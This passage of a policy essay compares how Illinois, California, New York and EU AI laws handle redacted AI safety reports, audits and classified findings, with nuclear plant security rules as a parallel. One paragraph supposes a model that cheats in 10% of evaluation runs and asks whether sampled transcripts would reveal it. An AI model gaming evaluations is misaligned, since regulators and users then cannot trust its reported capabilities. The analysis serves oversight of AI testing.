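An early version of the New York bill would have required large developers to hire third-party auditors, but legislators removed this requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois adopted such a requirement, and from 2028 a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the Illinois act's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and redactions. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the findings.

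The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the act. Since the audit also covers the redaction rules, the auditor should be able to say whether a redaction was necessary. For example, an auditor could compare the full report with the public one and find that the developer had removed an embarrassing score as a trade secret after its sales staff had shown it to customers.

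The developer may impose security restrictions on the auditor, such as inspection on its own premises, confidentiality requirements, and limits on note-taking and copying. These precautions are sensible for transcripts of successful attacks, but an auditor who cannot take notes will struggle to document a disagreement, and the act also requires audits to meet generally accepted auditing standards. A developer could allow notes that stay in a locked room on its premises, to protect the contents and still leave a record.

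The auditor writes a report, and the developer has 30 days to post a high-level summary and a copy of the report "with appropriate redactions". The developer also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and the Attorney General. Under the act, officials who ask to see the report also get a redacted version. The auditor, a private firm paid by the developer, may therefore know more about the withheld material than the officials who enforce the law.

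Under this arrangement, if the auditor concludes that a redaction was unjustified, the developer could redact that conclusion too. That would probably break the law, because the auditor's opinion is not a trade secret and reveals nothing dangerous. But the auditor might be the only outsider to notice, and it owes the developer confidentiality. The Illinois General Assembly could fix this by requiring the auditor to send its opinion on the redactions directly to the Attorney General. This would add little security risk, because the opinion need not contain the redacted material, but developers would have less control over what the state learns about them.

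The audit checks only whether the developer followed the act and its own framework. The act does not require the auditor to repeat the cyber tests or decide whether the developer chose a sensible threshold.

### California's 2026 laws on auditors

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on independent AI assessment, according to CIO Dive, a technology news site. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organisations", which are AI auditors with proven expertise in assessing risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards of independence, transparency and integrity.

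Neither appears to open redacted documents to outside inspection. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an entry on a legislation-tracking site, developers do not have to hire a verification organisation. A developer that does hire one can agree with it privately on what the organisation will see. Each organisation must send the Agency and the Legislature an annual report on its methods, governance and funding, but the report need not include findings about any particular model.

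SB 813 also lets these organisations redact material on the same grounds, with the same duties to explain redactions and keep the full text for five years. They can redact the reports they send to the Agency and the Legislature, which protects their test tasks but may leave the officials who supervise them with an incomplete account of their methods. The Agency can suspend or end an organisation's designation for failing to meet appropriate standards, but any gaps in that account will make it harder to judge whether the organisation meets them.

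A March 2026 draft of AB 1405 prohibited auditors from disclosing information without authorisation, according to the machine-generated summary in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*. Such a confidentiality duty may persuade developers to show auditors more. It would also make it riskier for an auditor to tell the public about a bad redaction, unless the rule includes an exception for reporting violations to the state.

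### When a federal agency says a finding is classified

In another invented case, a large developer is about to give a new model to a group of banks. In the developer's own tests, the model took over a simulated company network without help in 8 of 10 runs. The NSA has since run its classified benchmark and found that the model crosses the federal threshold and can exploit an unknown flaw in software used by power stations. An NSA official tells the developer that "the cyber finding" is classified, but California still requires a summary on the day the banks get access.

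The developer should first ask which finding the official means. The developer may leave out the NSA's tasks, threshold and scores, because SB 53 allows redactions both for national security and to comply with federal law. It may not need to use these redactions. SB 53 requires summaries of the assessments a developer carries out under its own framework, so if that framework does not use the NSA's test, the duty doesn't cover the NSA's results.

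The 8 of 10 result, however, is the developer's own, so the official cannot simply classify it, and the developer must still summarise it. The developer could withhold some details under the national security ground, which also covers unclassified information. A written request from the NSA would help to show that the redaction was necessary. But the developer would struggle to justify hiding the conclusion that the model can take over a network by itself, since AISI regularly publishes conclusions of this kind.

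The two sets of results may become hard to separate. If the NSA describes the power station flaw and the developer's staff then look for it, their new results may reveal what the NSA told them. The developer can avoid much of this problem by writing up its own assessment before the federal tests begin.

The public report would then contain the basic facts about the model, the developer's own cyber result, its safeguards and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It could also include a note such as "We have removed the results of a federal assessment because federal law prohibits us from releasing them." But the developer only has to describe a redaction as far as the reason for secrecy permits. If the NSA's involvement is itself classified, the developer may omit the note too, and readers would have no sign that anything was missing.

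SB 53 still prohibits the developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The developer can therefore stay silent about the NSA's result, but it cannot write that no assessment of the model found a serious cyber risk.

The redaction clause covers the documents a developer publishes, but not the confidential reports it sends to the Office of Emergency Services. Read literally, SB 53 might require the developer to send the Office the classified finding if it appears in an internal-use assessment. But SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the developer could not lawfully send classified information to officials without clearances. The NSA could instead brief a state official who holds a federal clearance, though SB 53 does not require it to.

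California's SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal government entity. The voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 is supposed to include nondisclosure terms. If those terms form a contract and forbid the developer from publishing a result, they could override the state's transparency duty even if nobody has classified the result. The word "strictly" suggests that the contract must prohibit publication, not merely allow the developer to keep the result confidential. The New York State Senate's text has no equivalent clause. A developer there would have to show that the redaction was necessary for one of the listed purposes, and a contract is not itself a federal law.

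Congress could remove the conflict by overriding the state laws, and the developer would then no longer have to provide a state summary. An executive order without a statute would not have this effect.

### Whether anyone could detect a false claim

Suppose instead that the developer invented the NSA instruction to hide an embarrassing result. An ordinary reader could not tell, and a FOIA request to the NSA would probably fail. If AISI had tested the same model, its report might show that the developer was hiding something, but AISI doesn't publish all its results.

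Executive Order 13526 requires classified documents to carry markings that identify who classified them and when they should become public. The Attorney General could also ask the developer for these details without asking for the contents, or ask the NSA to confirm that it gave the instruction. The NSA would not have to answer, and some of the markings might be sensitive. But a developer that could produce neither a marked document nor the name of an official would have trouble defending its redaction.

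The Illinois auditor could run a similar check. If the developer refused to show the auditor a supposedly classified document, the auditor could record the refusal in the report, which must describe the information the auditor reviewed.

The developer's own employees are the people most likely to expose a false claim. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a suspected violation to the Attorney General or a federal authority. According to Wilson Sonsini, they can also sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees. An employee can report a wholly invented claim without revealing classified information, but if part of the material really is classified, state law will not protect the employee from federal prosecution. Reporting to a federal official with the right clearance would then be safer.

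The fine is a modest deterrent. California's maximum of $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large, and a developer that expected a 10% chance of getting caught would face an expected fine of at most $100,000 per violation. The developer's relationship with the government may be a stronger deterrent. NSA staff can read the public report, so a developer that wants their help with its next model has good reason not to falsely claim that they gave it an instruction.

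## Confidential model reports under the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, developers of the most capable models must disclose much more to a regulator than to the public. The regulator is the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Developers who follow the EU's code of practice send it a confidential Model Report on each new model, with test results and sample transcripts. The public gets at most a summary. In California, by contrast, the unredacted text stays with the developer.

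### Duties and powers in the Act

The strictest rules apply to general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". These are models with frontier capabilities whose harmful effects, for example on public health or security, could spread widely across the EU. As adopted, the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

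Article 55 requires the developer of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate its systemic risks, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. Article 55 does not require the developer to publish its findings. Its final paragraph, reproduced in an online guide called *Article 55*, places any information the authorities obtain, including trade secrets, under the confidentiality rules of Article 78.

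Article 78 requires the Commission and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, investigations, public and national security interests, and information classified under EU or national law. They may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. This one provision covers interests that American law divides among classification, restricted information and trade secrecy. Article 78 does not require the Commission to publish a summary of what it learns.

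The public could ask the Commission for a Model Report under the EU's general rules on access to documents, but the request would probably fail. If release would undermine public security, the Commission can refuse without weighing the public interest in release. It can also refuse a request in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favors release. A requester can challenge a refusal in the EU's courts, though this is unlikely to be quicker than a FOIA lawsuit.

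The Commission can demand more information than a developer volunteers. The European Commission's *Article 91* lets it request a developer's documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. Each request must mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, the office can test the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* also lets the Commission request access to the model's source code and appoint independent experts to do the testing.

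*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission request a model's trained parameters, and any level of access that the developer's own employees have, when evaluating a model. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, which stops the developer from recording the test tasks. When the Commission appoints an expert, it considers the expert's contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. The expert must keep what they learn confidential.

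### The Model Report

The detailed reporting rules are in a voluntary code, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signatories are to give the AI Office a Model Report by the time they place a model on the market. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act. A developer that follows neither the Code nor an official European standard has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

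The table compares what the Code requires in the Model Report with what it requires in the public summary.

| Part of the evaluation | Model Report | Public summary |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | A description of the tests and tasks | Not required |
| Elicitation | How the developer brought out the model's capabilities | Not required |
| Scores | All results relevant to systemic risk, with human comparisons where available | A high-level description of the results |
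| Transcripts | At least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, plus any others that materially inform the understanding of a risk | Not required |
| Verdict | A detailed justification for treating the risks as acceptable, including safety margins | Part of the high-level description |
| Safeguards | All of them, including the limitations of the safety measures | A high-level description |

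The AI Office also receives the developer's safety framework, which contains its thresholds. A developer must normally update the Model Report for its most capable models at least every six months.

The transcripts let the AI Office check whether a score means what the developer claims, but five samples may be too few to reveal a problem. If a model cheated in 10% of its runs, five random transcripts would have only a 41% chance of including one of those runs. The AI Office would need 29 transcripts for a 95% chance. The Code lets the office ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further samples, but staff would first have to suspect that five were too few, and then recognise the cheating in the transcripts.

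The Code also calls for independent external evaluators to test the model, in addition to the developer's own staff. They should get adequate access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, and enough time, which the Code suggests means at least 20 business days in most cases. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without their permission. The developer can skip external testing if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched properly and could not find a qualified evaluator.

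The developer chooses the evaluators and must explain its choice in the Model Report. Any reports the evaluators have written go to the AI Office, as far as existing confidentiality duties allow. The evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, so they could in principle tell the public more than the developer does. But the Code does not override a confidentiality agreement, and an evaluator that hopes for more work may accept a strict one.

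A developer can submit its full Model Report to the AI Office on the day it launches a model. It can take up to 15 business days longer if it first submits a shorter interim report and the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. The AI Office may therefore learn about a dangerous capability only after customers have started using the model, whereas the American framework provides for access before release. Developers also don't have to submit a Model Report for a model that they use internally and never place on the European market.

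### What the public receives

Under Measure 10.2 of the Code, signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The developer initially decides whether publication is necessary. It could read the condition narrowly and conclude that publication is rarely necessary because the AI Office already has the full report. On a broader reading, publication is necessary for almost any model with new cyber capabilities, because outside researchers and network defenders help to assess and reduce risks. The broader reading seems closer to the Code's purpose, since the narrow one would leave Measure 10.2 with almost no effect.

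A developer that does publish a summary may remove material to avoid undermining its safety or security measures and to protect "sensitive commercial information". Unlike California's SB 53, the Code does not require the developer to mark what it removed or give reasons. The developer also does not have to publish a summary if the model is similarly safe to an earlier one, or safer.

These permitted removals do not expressly cover an unpatched flaw in another company's software. This is unlikely to matter, because the summary only has to be high-level, so a developer can leave the flaw out.

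The two laws partly compensate for each other when a developer sells the same model in both the EU and California, because the AI Office can see the results behind the report that California makes public. If a developer told Californians that its model had failed to take over a test network, but the Model Report recorded eight successes in ten runs, the AI Office could notice the contradiction. It could not send the Model Report to California's Attorney General without a confidentiality arrangement, which Article 78 requires before the Commission can share confidential information with foreign regulators.

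### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests, one about safety and security and the other, sent to more than 30 companies, about copyright and training data. In an interview for Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent humans or AI from stealing their models, how much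 access they give external evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations and how they monitor models after release.

Virkkunen would not name the companies. She confirmed only that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received requests, and said others had not because the Commission was already in close contact with them. In October, cash.ch's news agency report *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. Arab 48 reported the same month that the Commission was reviewing the replies, and noted that a request does not establish a violation.

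The Commission is also building secure environments to run its own tests and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about these environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German technology site Heise. The Commission declined to give details. It could easily defend keeping the test tasks secret, but it could still say how many models it plans to test and whether it will publish any results.

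Coverage of these first requests mentions no summary published under Measure 10.2, and no complaint that one says too little. It may be hard to tell whether a developer has published one, because large developers already release long documents about their new models, called system cards, and could present these as their summaries. A reader who found a system card uninformative would not know whether the developer considered more detail unnecessary, removed it for security or never included it in the Model Report.

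There is better evidence about the summary of training data that the Act also requires developers to publish. Euractiv reported that many developers have published only cursory information or none. The comparison is imperfect because a training data summary could expose a developer to copyright claims, which gives the developer another reason to be vague. But it suggests that developers may not publish useful summaries of their Model Reports unless the AI Office insists, especially since the duty to publish under Measure 10.2 is conditional and the duty to summarise training data is not.

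### When the United States has classified a finding

Suppose the invented developer from the Californian example wants to sell its model in Europe. It can give the AI Office the full results of its own test, in which the model took over a simulated company network in 8 of 10 runs.

The NSA's classified finding that the model can exploit an unknown flaw in power station software is a harder case. An employee who sent it to Brussels without permission could face prosecution. But the Code calls for all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, and does not clearly limit these to tests the developer ran. It also calls for the developer to report whether input from external actors, which may include governments, informed the decision to release the model. If the NSA's finding led the developer to add safeguards, the developer would struggle to explain its decision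 without mentioning the finding.

Measure 7.7 of the Code lets a developer redact the Model Report it submits to the AI Office only where redactions are "required by national security laws to which Signatories are subject". This wording is not limited to European laws, so an American developer can reasonably apply it to American classification rules. The exception is narrower than SB 53's in other respects, because a developer cannot remove trade secrets from the AI Office's copy and a law must require the redaction. As in New York, the nondisclosure terms in the voluntary American framework would probably not justify redactions on their own.

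Samwald and colleagues did not include the same exception in every measure. Measure 1.4 gives the AI Office "unredacted" access to the developer's safety framework and does not mention national security. A developer that wrote the NSA's classified threshold into its framework would create a conflict that Measure 7.7 does not resolve. It could avoid the conflict by keeping its own threshold separate.

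The Code also cannot limit the Commission's powers under the Act. If the AI Office found a gap in a Model Report, the Commission could request the missing information under Article 91, which has no express exception for foreign secrecy laws. The developer would have to choose between breaking American law and risking a European fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission has to consider proportionality when it sets the amount, so the developer could argue that a fine for obeying a criminal law would be disproportionate.

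The AI Act's national security exclusion does not solve this problem. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* excludes AI systems that are placed on the market or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". A model sold to banks and the general public is therefore not excluded, even if an intelligence agency also uses it. The same paragraph protects the powers of EU member states over national security, but not those of the United States. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* bases the exclusion for military and defence uses partly on a treaty provision that reserves national security to the member states.

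*The AI Act National Security Exception*, an article on the legal site Verfassungsblog, argues that the exclusion contradicts earlier EU case law and that national security is hard to separate from public security in practice. The same difficulty would arise with the flaw in the power station software. The US government might treat the flaw as a national security secret, while the AI Office would regard it as evidence of a risk to public security, a kind of risk it exists to regulate.

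Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union may also offer protection, because it lets a member state withhold information if the state considers disclosure contrary to the essential interests of its security. Only member states can invoke it, not the developer or the US government. France could use it to withhold the results of a French intelligence agency's test. If the NSA shared its finding with Germany in confidence, Germany might also refuse to pass it on, but it would have to connect disclosure to its own essential security interests. The EU's Court of Justice interprets the exception strictly and expects the state to show that relying on it is necessary.

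The two governments could also share the finding directly. The EU and the United States signed an agreement in 2007 on protecting each other's classified information, and it covers the Commission. It does not oblige Washington to share anything, and the recipients in Brussels would need clearances and secure facilities. There seems to be no public agreement specifically on sharing AI evaluations, although the unpublished American framework could provide for it. It might be enough for the AI Office's purposes if the NSA confirmed that it had found a serious cyber capability, without identifying the software or the test.

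If Washington refused, the AI Office could test the model for the same capability itself under Article 92, without the NSA's report. Its tests might miss the particular flaw in the power station software, but they could still show that the model finds flaws of this kind. This seems to be the best solution for a regulator with the necessary staff, because the EU would control the evidence.

American export controls could block this route. A letter like the one Anthropic received in June, without an exception for regulators, would presumably stop a developer from giving a model's trained parameters to European evaluators. The developer might then withhold the model from Europe. That would avoid the immediate conflict, but European defenders would lose access to the model while attackers elsewhere might still obtain it.

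The conflict may be rare, because the NSA might tell a developer only that its model crossed the threshold, and the developer cannot give the AI Office details it never received. But that verdict would still be relevant to the model's risk, and if the verdict is classified, the same conflict arises.

### Whether the regulator's access is enough

One objection to the European arrangement is that confidentiality leaves the public dependent on the AI Office. Outsiders cannot check whether the developer chose sensible tests, whether the AI Office noticed a weakness in them or whether it went easy on a company for political reasons. If the office takes no action after receiving a Model Report, they cannot tell whether the model is acceptably safe or nobody has read the report properly. The public summary does little to help, because the developer writes it and may not have to publish it.

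One argument for confidential reports is that a regulator with full access and legal powers can do more than the public could with a longer summary. It can read the transcripts, request more, test the model and order changes. In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment. A journalist who spots a problem in a public report has to rely on someone else to act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the AI Office's choices in its first months of enforcement will help determine whether developers take the Code seriously or treat it as a voluntary gesture.

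The reply is convincing about the regulator's powers, but it doesn't help outsiders tell whether the regulator uses them. The AI Office could reduce this problem with little risk to security by publishing how many Model Reports it has received, how many contained national security redactions and how many models it has tested. It could also publish a short conclusion after each test. If many reports contained redactions, the European Parliament would know that the office lacked information, without learning what had been redacted.

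The European Commission already has a procedure for showing withheld documents to a few outsiders. When it proposes to fine a developer, its implementing regulation normally lets the developer's external lawyers and technical experts see the whole file without redactions, except for the authorities' internal documents. These people must not be employees of the developer or pass on what they read, and they may have to read the file on the Commission's premises. FOIA has no equivalent of this limited release. But the procedure is meant for developers contesting a proposed fine, and it gives no access to a researcher who thinks the Commission is too lenient.

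The scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise on the Act, comes closer to filling that role. It can ask the Commission to request information from a developer if its work requires it, and can formally alert the AI Office to a systemic risk. An alert can lead to a test under Article 92, but the AI Office decides whether to run one. A panel member who disagreed with that decision would still have to keep any confidential evidence from the public.

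## Nuclear plant security: public rules with secret details

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants, has regulated with a partly secret threshold for almost 50 years. It publishes a general description of the attack a plant must be able to withstand, called the design basis threat, but restricts access to details such as the number of attackers. It also stages mock attacks on the plants and publishes the overall results without naming the plants that fail. This is the closest older parallel to the NSA's classified threshold for AI models, though the NRC tells the public much more about its threshold than the NSA does.

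### The published threat

The Code of Federal Regulations sets out the design basis threat in *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*. For sabotage, it describes attackers who are well trained and willing to die, and who may arrive in several groups and have help from someone inside the plant. They carry explosives and automatic weapons with silencers, and may use vehicles on land or water. Plants must also prepare for truck bombs, boat bombs, an internal threat and cyberattacks.

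The regulation does not give the number of attackers or the size of the bombs. Plant owners need these details to plan a defence, so they receive them in restricted documents.

Even a general description lets people argue about what the rule covers. Anyone can see from the rule that a plant must defend against a boat bomb but not a hijacked airliner. The entry on cyberattacks, however, reads only "A cyber attack", so readers learn almost nothing from it. A published threshold for AI would need to be closer in detail to the description of the armed assault. For example, it might cover any model that "can take control of a hardened company network without human help".

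### From secret orders to a public rule

The NRC adopted the first design basis threat in 1977, according to *Public Citizen v. NRC* (Hall, 2009), a federal appeals court decision. The NRC added vehicle bombs to the threat in 1994, after an intrusion at a nuclear plant and the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it tightened security through a series of unpublished orders to plant owners. Its orders of April 2003 changed the design basis threat itself.

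Public Citizen, one of the groups that later asked the White House to publish its AI framework, sued together with San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a Californian community group. They argued that the NRC had changed a public rule without the public procedure required by law. The suit ended when the NRC agreed to follow that procedure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2005) then proposed writing the requirements from its secret April 2003 orders into the general rule. This gave the public its first chance to comment, about two and a half years after the orders. The NRC issued the final version of the rule in March 2007.

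The public could debate the kinds of attack but not the number of attackers. Congress had told the NRC to consider 12 factors, including threats from the water and the air. Another California group, the Committee to Bridge the Gap, wanted plants to prepare for as many attackers as there were on 11 September and to build steel shields against aircraft. The final rule added boat bombs and cyberattacks but left out attacks from the air. The NRC said that the rule covered only threats that a private security force could reasonably be expected to fight off, and that the military and other agencies were responsible for stopping aircraft.

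Public Citizen, Mothers for Peace and New York State challenged this exclusion and lost. Judge Hall found the NRC's explanation reasonable. She also rejected the argument that the NRC should not have relied on information the public could not see. She reasoned that the Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC keep security information secret, and that an agency making this kind of rule may draw on its own files and expertise.

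Judge Sidney Thomas agreed with her about secrecy but dissented on air attacks. The NRC had said its own engineering studies showed that an aircraft was unlikely to both damage a reactor core and release dangerous radioactivity. Thomas pointed out that every study in the court record, including some the NRC had commissioned, suggested that some plants might not withstand the impact. The challengers could contest the scope of the rule because it was public, but they had little chance of winning a factual dispute when the agency's best evidence was secret.

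The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still proposes changes in public. In June 2026, its *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) invited comments on a broad relaxation of its security rules, which the NRC expects to save the industry at least $557 million over 30 years. Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001*, objected that under the proposal, the NRC would not count a deliberate meltdown as sabotage if the projected radiation doses to the public stayed within its limits. Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long campaigned for stricter nuclear security. Whether or not he is right, he could see the change in the threshold and object before it took effect. Nobody outside the government and its chosen partners can see or object to changes in the NSA's threshold in this way.

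### The mock attacks

Since 2005 the Atomic Energy Act has required the NRC to evaluate security at each plant at least every three years, using mock attacks called force-on-force exercises. These must simulate the design basis threat as closely as practicable, and the NRC must limit conflicts of interest that could affect the result. Such conflicts were a concern because, after the NRC relaunched the exercises in 2004, the industry hired the security company Wackenhut to supply the attackers, although its guards also protected about half of the plants.

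The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how the exercises worked in 2025. Inspectors visited the plant, studied its defences and rehearsed attacks on a model of the site. They then wrote scenarios aimed at possible weaknesses, with help from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command. A mock adversary force carried these out against one group of guards, using simulated weapons and explosives, while another group protected the plant as usual.

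The attackers try to simulate destroying a "target set", the smallest combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably cause serious damage to the reactor core or expose the spent fuel. The NRC sorts the results into four categories.

| Outcome | What happened | Exercises in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards carried out the plant's approved defence plan effectively | 30 |
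| Marginal | The guards saved part of the target set, but the attackers "destroyed" the rest | 1 |
| Ineffective | The guards did not carry out the defence plan effectively | 2 |
| Indeterminate | Something distorted the exercise too much to judge the result | 0 |

These 33 exercises took place during 18 inspections, 17 of them at power plants and one at a factory that processes weapons-usable uranium. Three more were canceled because of bad weather and a government shutdown.

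When an exercise reveals a significant weakness, the plant must add temporary protection where appropriate, then develop and carry out a permanent fix. An ineffective exercise has also counted as a formal finding, which the plant must enter in its programme for correcting problems.

Plants did much worse in the 1990s. By 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and 27 of those tested had failed to stop mock attackers from causing a simulated meltdown, according to Lyman. They failed even though their owners had strengthened the defences before the tests. The NRC cancelled the programme that summer and reinstated it only after dissenting staff leaked their concerns to the press. The NRC recorded no ineffective exercises in 2020 or 2024 and two in 2025, so results vary more from year to year than Lyman's estimate that five to ten percent of plants still fail annually suggests.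 The old and new failure rates are not strictly comparable, because the NRC has changed the tests several times. The large drop is still encouraging, and outsiders know about it only because the totals are public.

### What the annual report leaves out

The Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to send Congress an unclassified report on these evaluations every year, with a classified version if needed. In practice, the NRC puts the details of each finding in a separate enclosure that is unclassified but not public.

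The report covering 2025 lists 162 security inspections and 64 findings, 48% fewer findings than the year before. The NRC attributes the drop largely to fewer problems in areas such as cybersecurity and access control, and to a change in how it inspects. Power plants accounted for 61 of the findings, and 41 of these concerned cybersecurity. Readers can therefore see which security problems are most common at power plants without learning which plant has which weakness.

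But the colour codes can mislead. The NRC rates most findings on a scale from green, for very low significance, through white and yellow to red. Every ineffective exercise since 2018 led to a green finding. Someone who sees a green security finding against a local plant cannot tell whether an inspector found a minor lapse or the guards failed to defend the reactor in a simulated attack.

The annual report may soon contain less information. In *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*, King (2026), the NRC's top staff official, proposed that the agency stop labeling exercises effective or ineffective and stop treating an ineffective exercise as a finding in itself. He argued that simulations and time-outs can distort the result, and that the labels had created a "win or lose" mindset and led to disputes over scenarios. He acknowledged that the report would need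 a new format because it would no longer have formal outcomes to list. The commissioners approved the change in April 2026. King's concern about distorted results is reasonable, but the NRC already had the "indeterminate" category for such cases. It could have kept publishing the totals with a warning about their limits.

The commissioners also let plants write their own attack scenarios, subject to the NRC's approval. They went further than King had proposed and decided that, after the 2026–2028 inspection cycle, the NRC should only observe one exercise that each plant conducts itself (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). Lyman considers this legally dubious. The Atomic Energy Act says the Commission "shall conduct security evaluations" that include exercises, but the passage King quotes does not specify who must run the exercises, so the NRC can at least argue that the change is legal.

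The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) defended the new scenario process by saying that it makes better use of the plants' resources and that the NRC keeps the power to review and approve scenarios. That power gives some protection against an easy scenario, but less against a mock attacker who doesn't try very hard. Outsiders who see neither the scenario nor the result could not tell a hard test from an easy one. The same problem would arise if an AI developer tested its own model under a regulator's supervision and published only that it had completed the test.

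### The withdrawal of security findings in 2004

The NRC has also changed what it publishes about individual plants. In August 2004 it stopped posting security inspection results on its website, arguing that they could help someone choose a target. People living near a plant could no longer find out whether inspectors had found any security problems there.

The NRC later made some of this information public again. It resumed publishing the cover letters of security inspection reports, without the sensitive details, and the 2005 law added the annual report. The NRC's website now shows whether a plant's security finding was green or something worse, but it does not distinguish between white, yellow and red findings or describe the weakness behind them.

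This compromise seems better than complete silence. A resident who learns that a plant has a serious security problem can ask the owner and elected officials what they are doing about it, but an attacker still has to find out what the problem is. The NRC could also publish the colour once the plant has fixed the problem, since an attacker gains little from knowing how serious a former weakness was.

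### Safeguards Information

Much of the withheld material is Safeguards Information, a restricted but unclassified category that Congress created in 1980. It covers detailed security measures at nuclear facilities, such as guards' response plans and alarm layouts. The NRC may restrict such information only if its release could reasonably be expected to do significant harm by making theft or sabotage significantly more likely. It must also use the minimum restrictions needed.

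Unlike ordinary classification, the category covers documents that a private company writes about its own plant, even if the government does not own or control them, and it requires anyone who obtains the information to protect it, including people without an NRC licence. Because a statute protects the information, the NRC can refuse freedom of information requests for it under Exemption 3.

To see Safeguards Information, people need a reason connected to their work or to a legal proceeding, and they must pass a background check that includes fingerprinting and a search of FBI criminal records. They do not need a security clearance, which would usually take a guard, an engineer or a local police officer much longer to obtain.

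Members of the public who contest a licence can also apply to see the secret material. When the NRC announces an opportunity for a hearing that may involve such material, it typically gives them ten days to request access. They have to show that they are likely to have a legal stake in the case, explain why they need the particular information and show that they or their expert can understand it. If the NRC's staff refuse a request, the person who made it can appeal to a hearing officer or a licensing board. Those who are given access must keep the material secret, and any hearing where it is discussed is closed to the public.

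In 1977, during a dispute over the operating licence for the Diablo Canyon plant in California, an NRC appeal board held that challengers could see the plant's security plan under a protective order if they had a qualified expert. The challenger's expert is then a cleared outsider with a reason to look for mistakes. An AI regulator could give similar access to an expert chosen by a consumer group or a rival developer, although a rival's expert would need strict limits on the work they did afterwards.

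### The limits of clearing challengers

A dispute over the same plant shows how easily an agency can withhold this kind of access. Mothers for Peace objected to a plan to store spent nuclear fuel at Diablo Canyon because the NRC had refused to consider terrorist attacks in its environmental review. In 2006 the appeals court ruled for the group, holding that security concerns might justify changing the usual public procedure but did not excuse the NRC from considering the risk or hearing the public's contributions.

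The NRC's staff then assessed the risk using secret attack scenarios. They concluded that even the most severe plausible attack would probably give the nearest resident a radiation dose well below 5 rem, the annual limit for American nuclear workers, and that the storage site would have no significant effect on the environment. Mothers for Peace suspected that the staff had left out an attack that set fire to the fuel and its zirconium cladding, since such a fire could contaminate a wide area. The group asked to see the scenarios in a closed hearing.

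The NRC refused, but it gave the group a list of the documents and the FOIA exemptions that applied to them, and let the group dispute those exemptions without seeing the contents. The NRC staff also assured the commissioners that it knew about the fire scenarios and that they did not change its conclusion.

In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (Thomas, 2011), the appeals court upheld the NRC's refusal to hold a closed hearing. Judge Thomas, who had dissented in the aircraft case, wrote that no statute required one in an environmental review. He accepted that the group's lawyer and expert might already have the right clearances and that the NRC might have procedures for such a hearing, but he left it to the NRC to decide whether the benefit outweighed the risk of a leak.

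The NRC's concern about leaks was legitimate, because even a careful expert may accidentally reveal something. Its claim that access would not help it judge the environmental review is less convincing, because a cleared expert might have settled the group's specific suspicion by checking whether the fire scenario was in the files. Instead, the court relied on the staff's assurance about their own work. If legislators want cleared outsiders to check secret AI tests, they need to create an enforceable right of access, because a clearance alone may not be enough.

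### Restricted Data and the *Progressive* case

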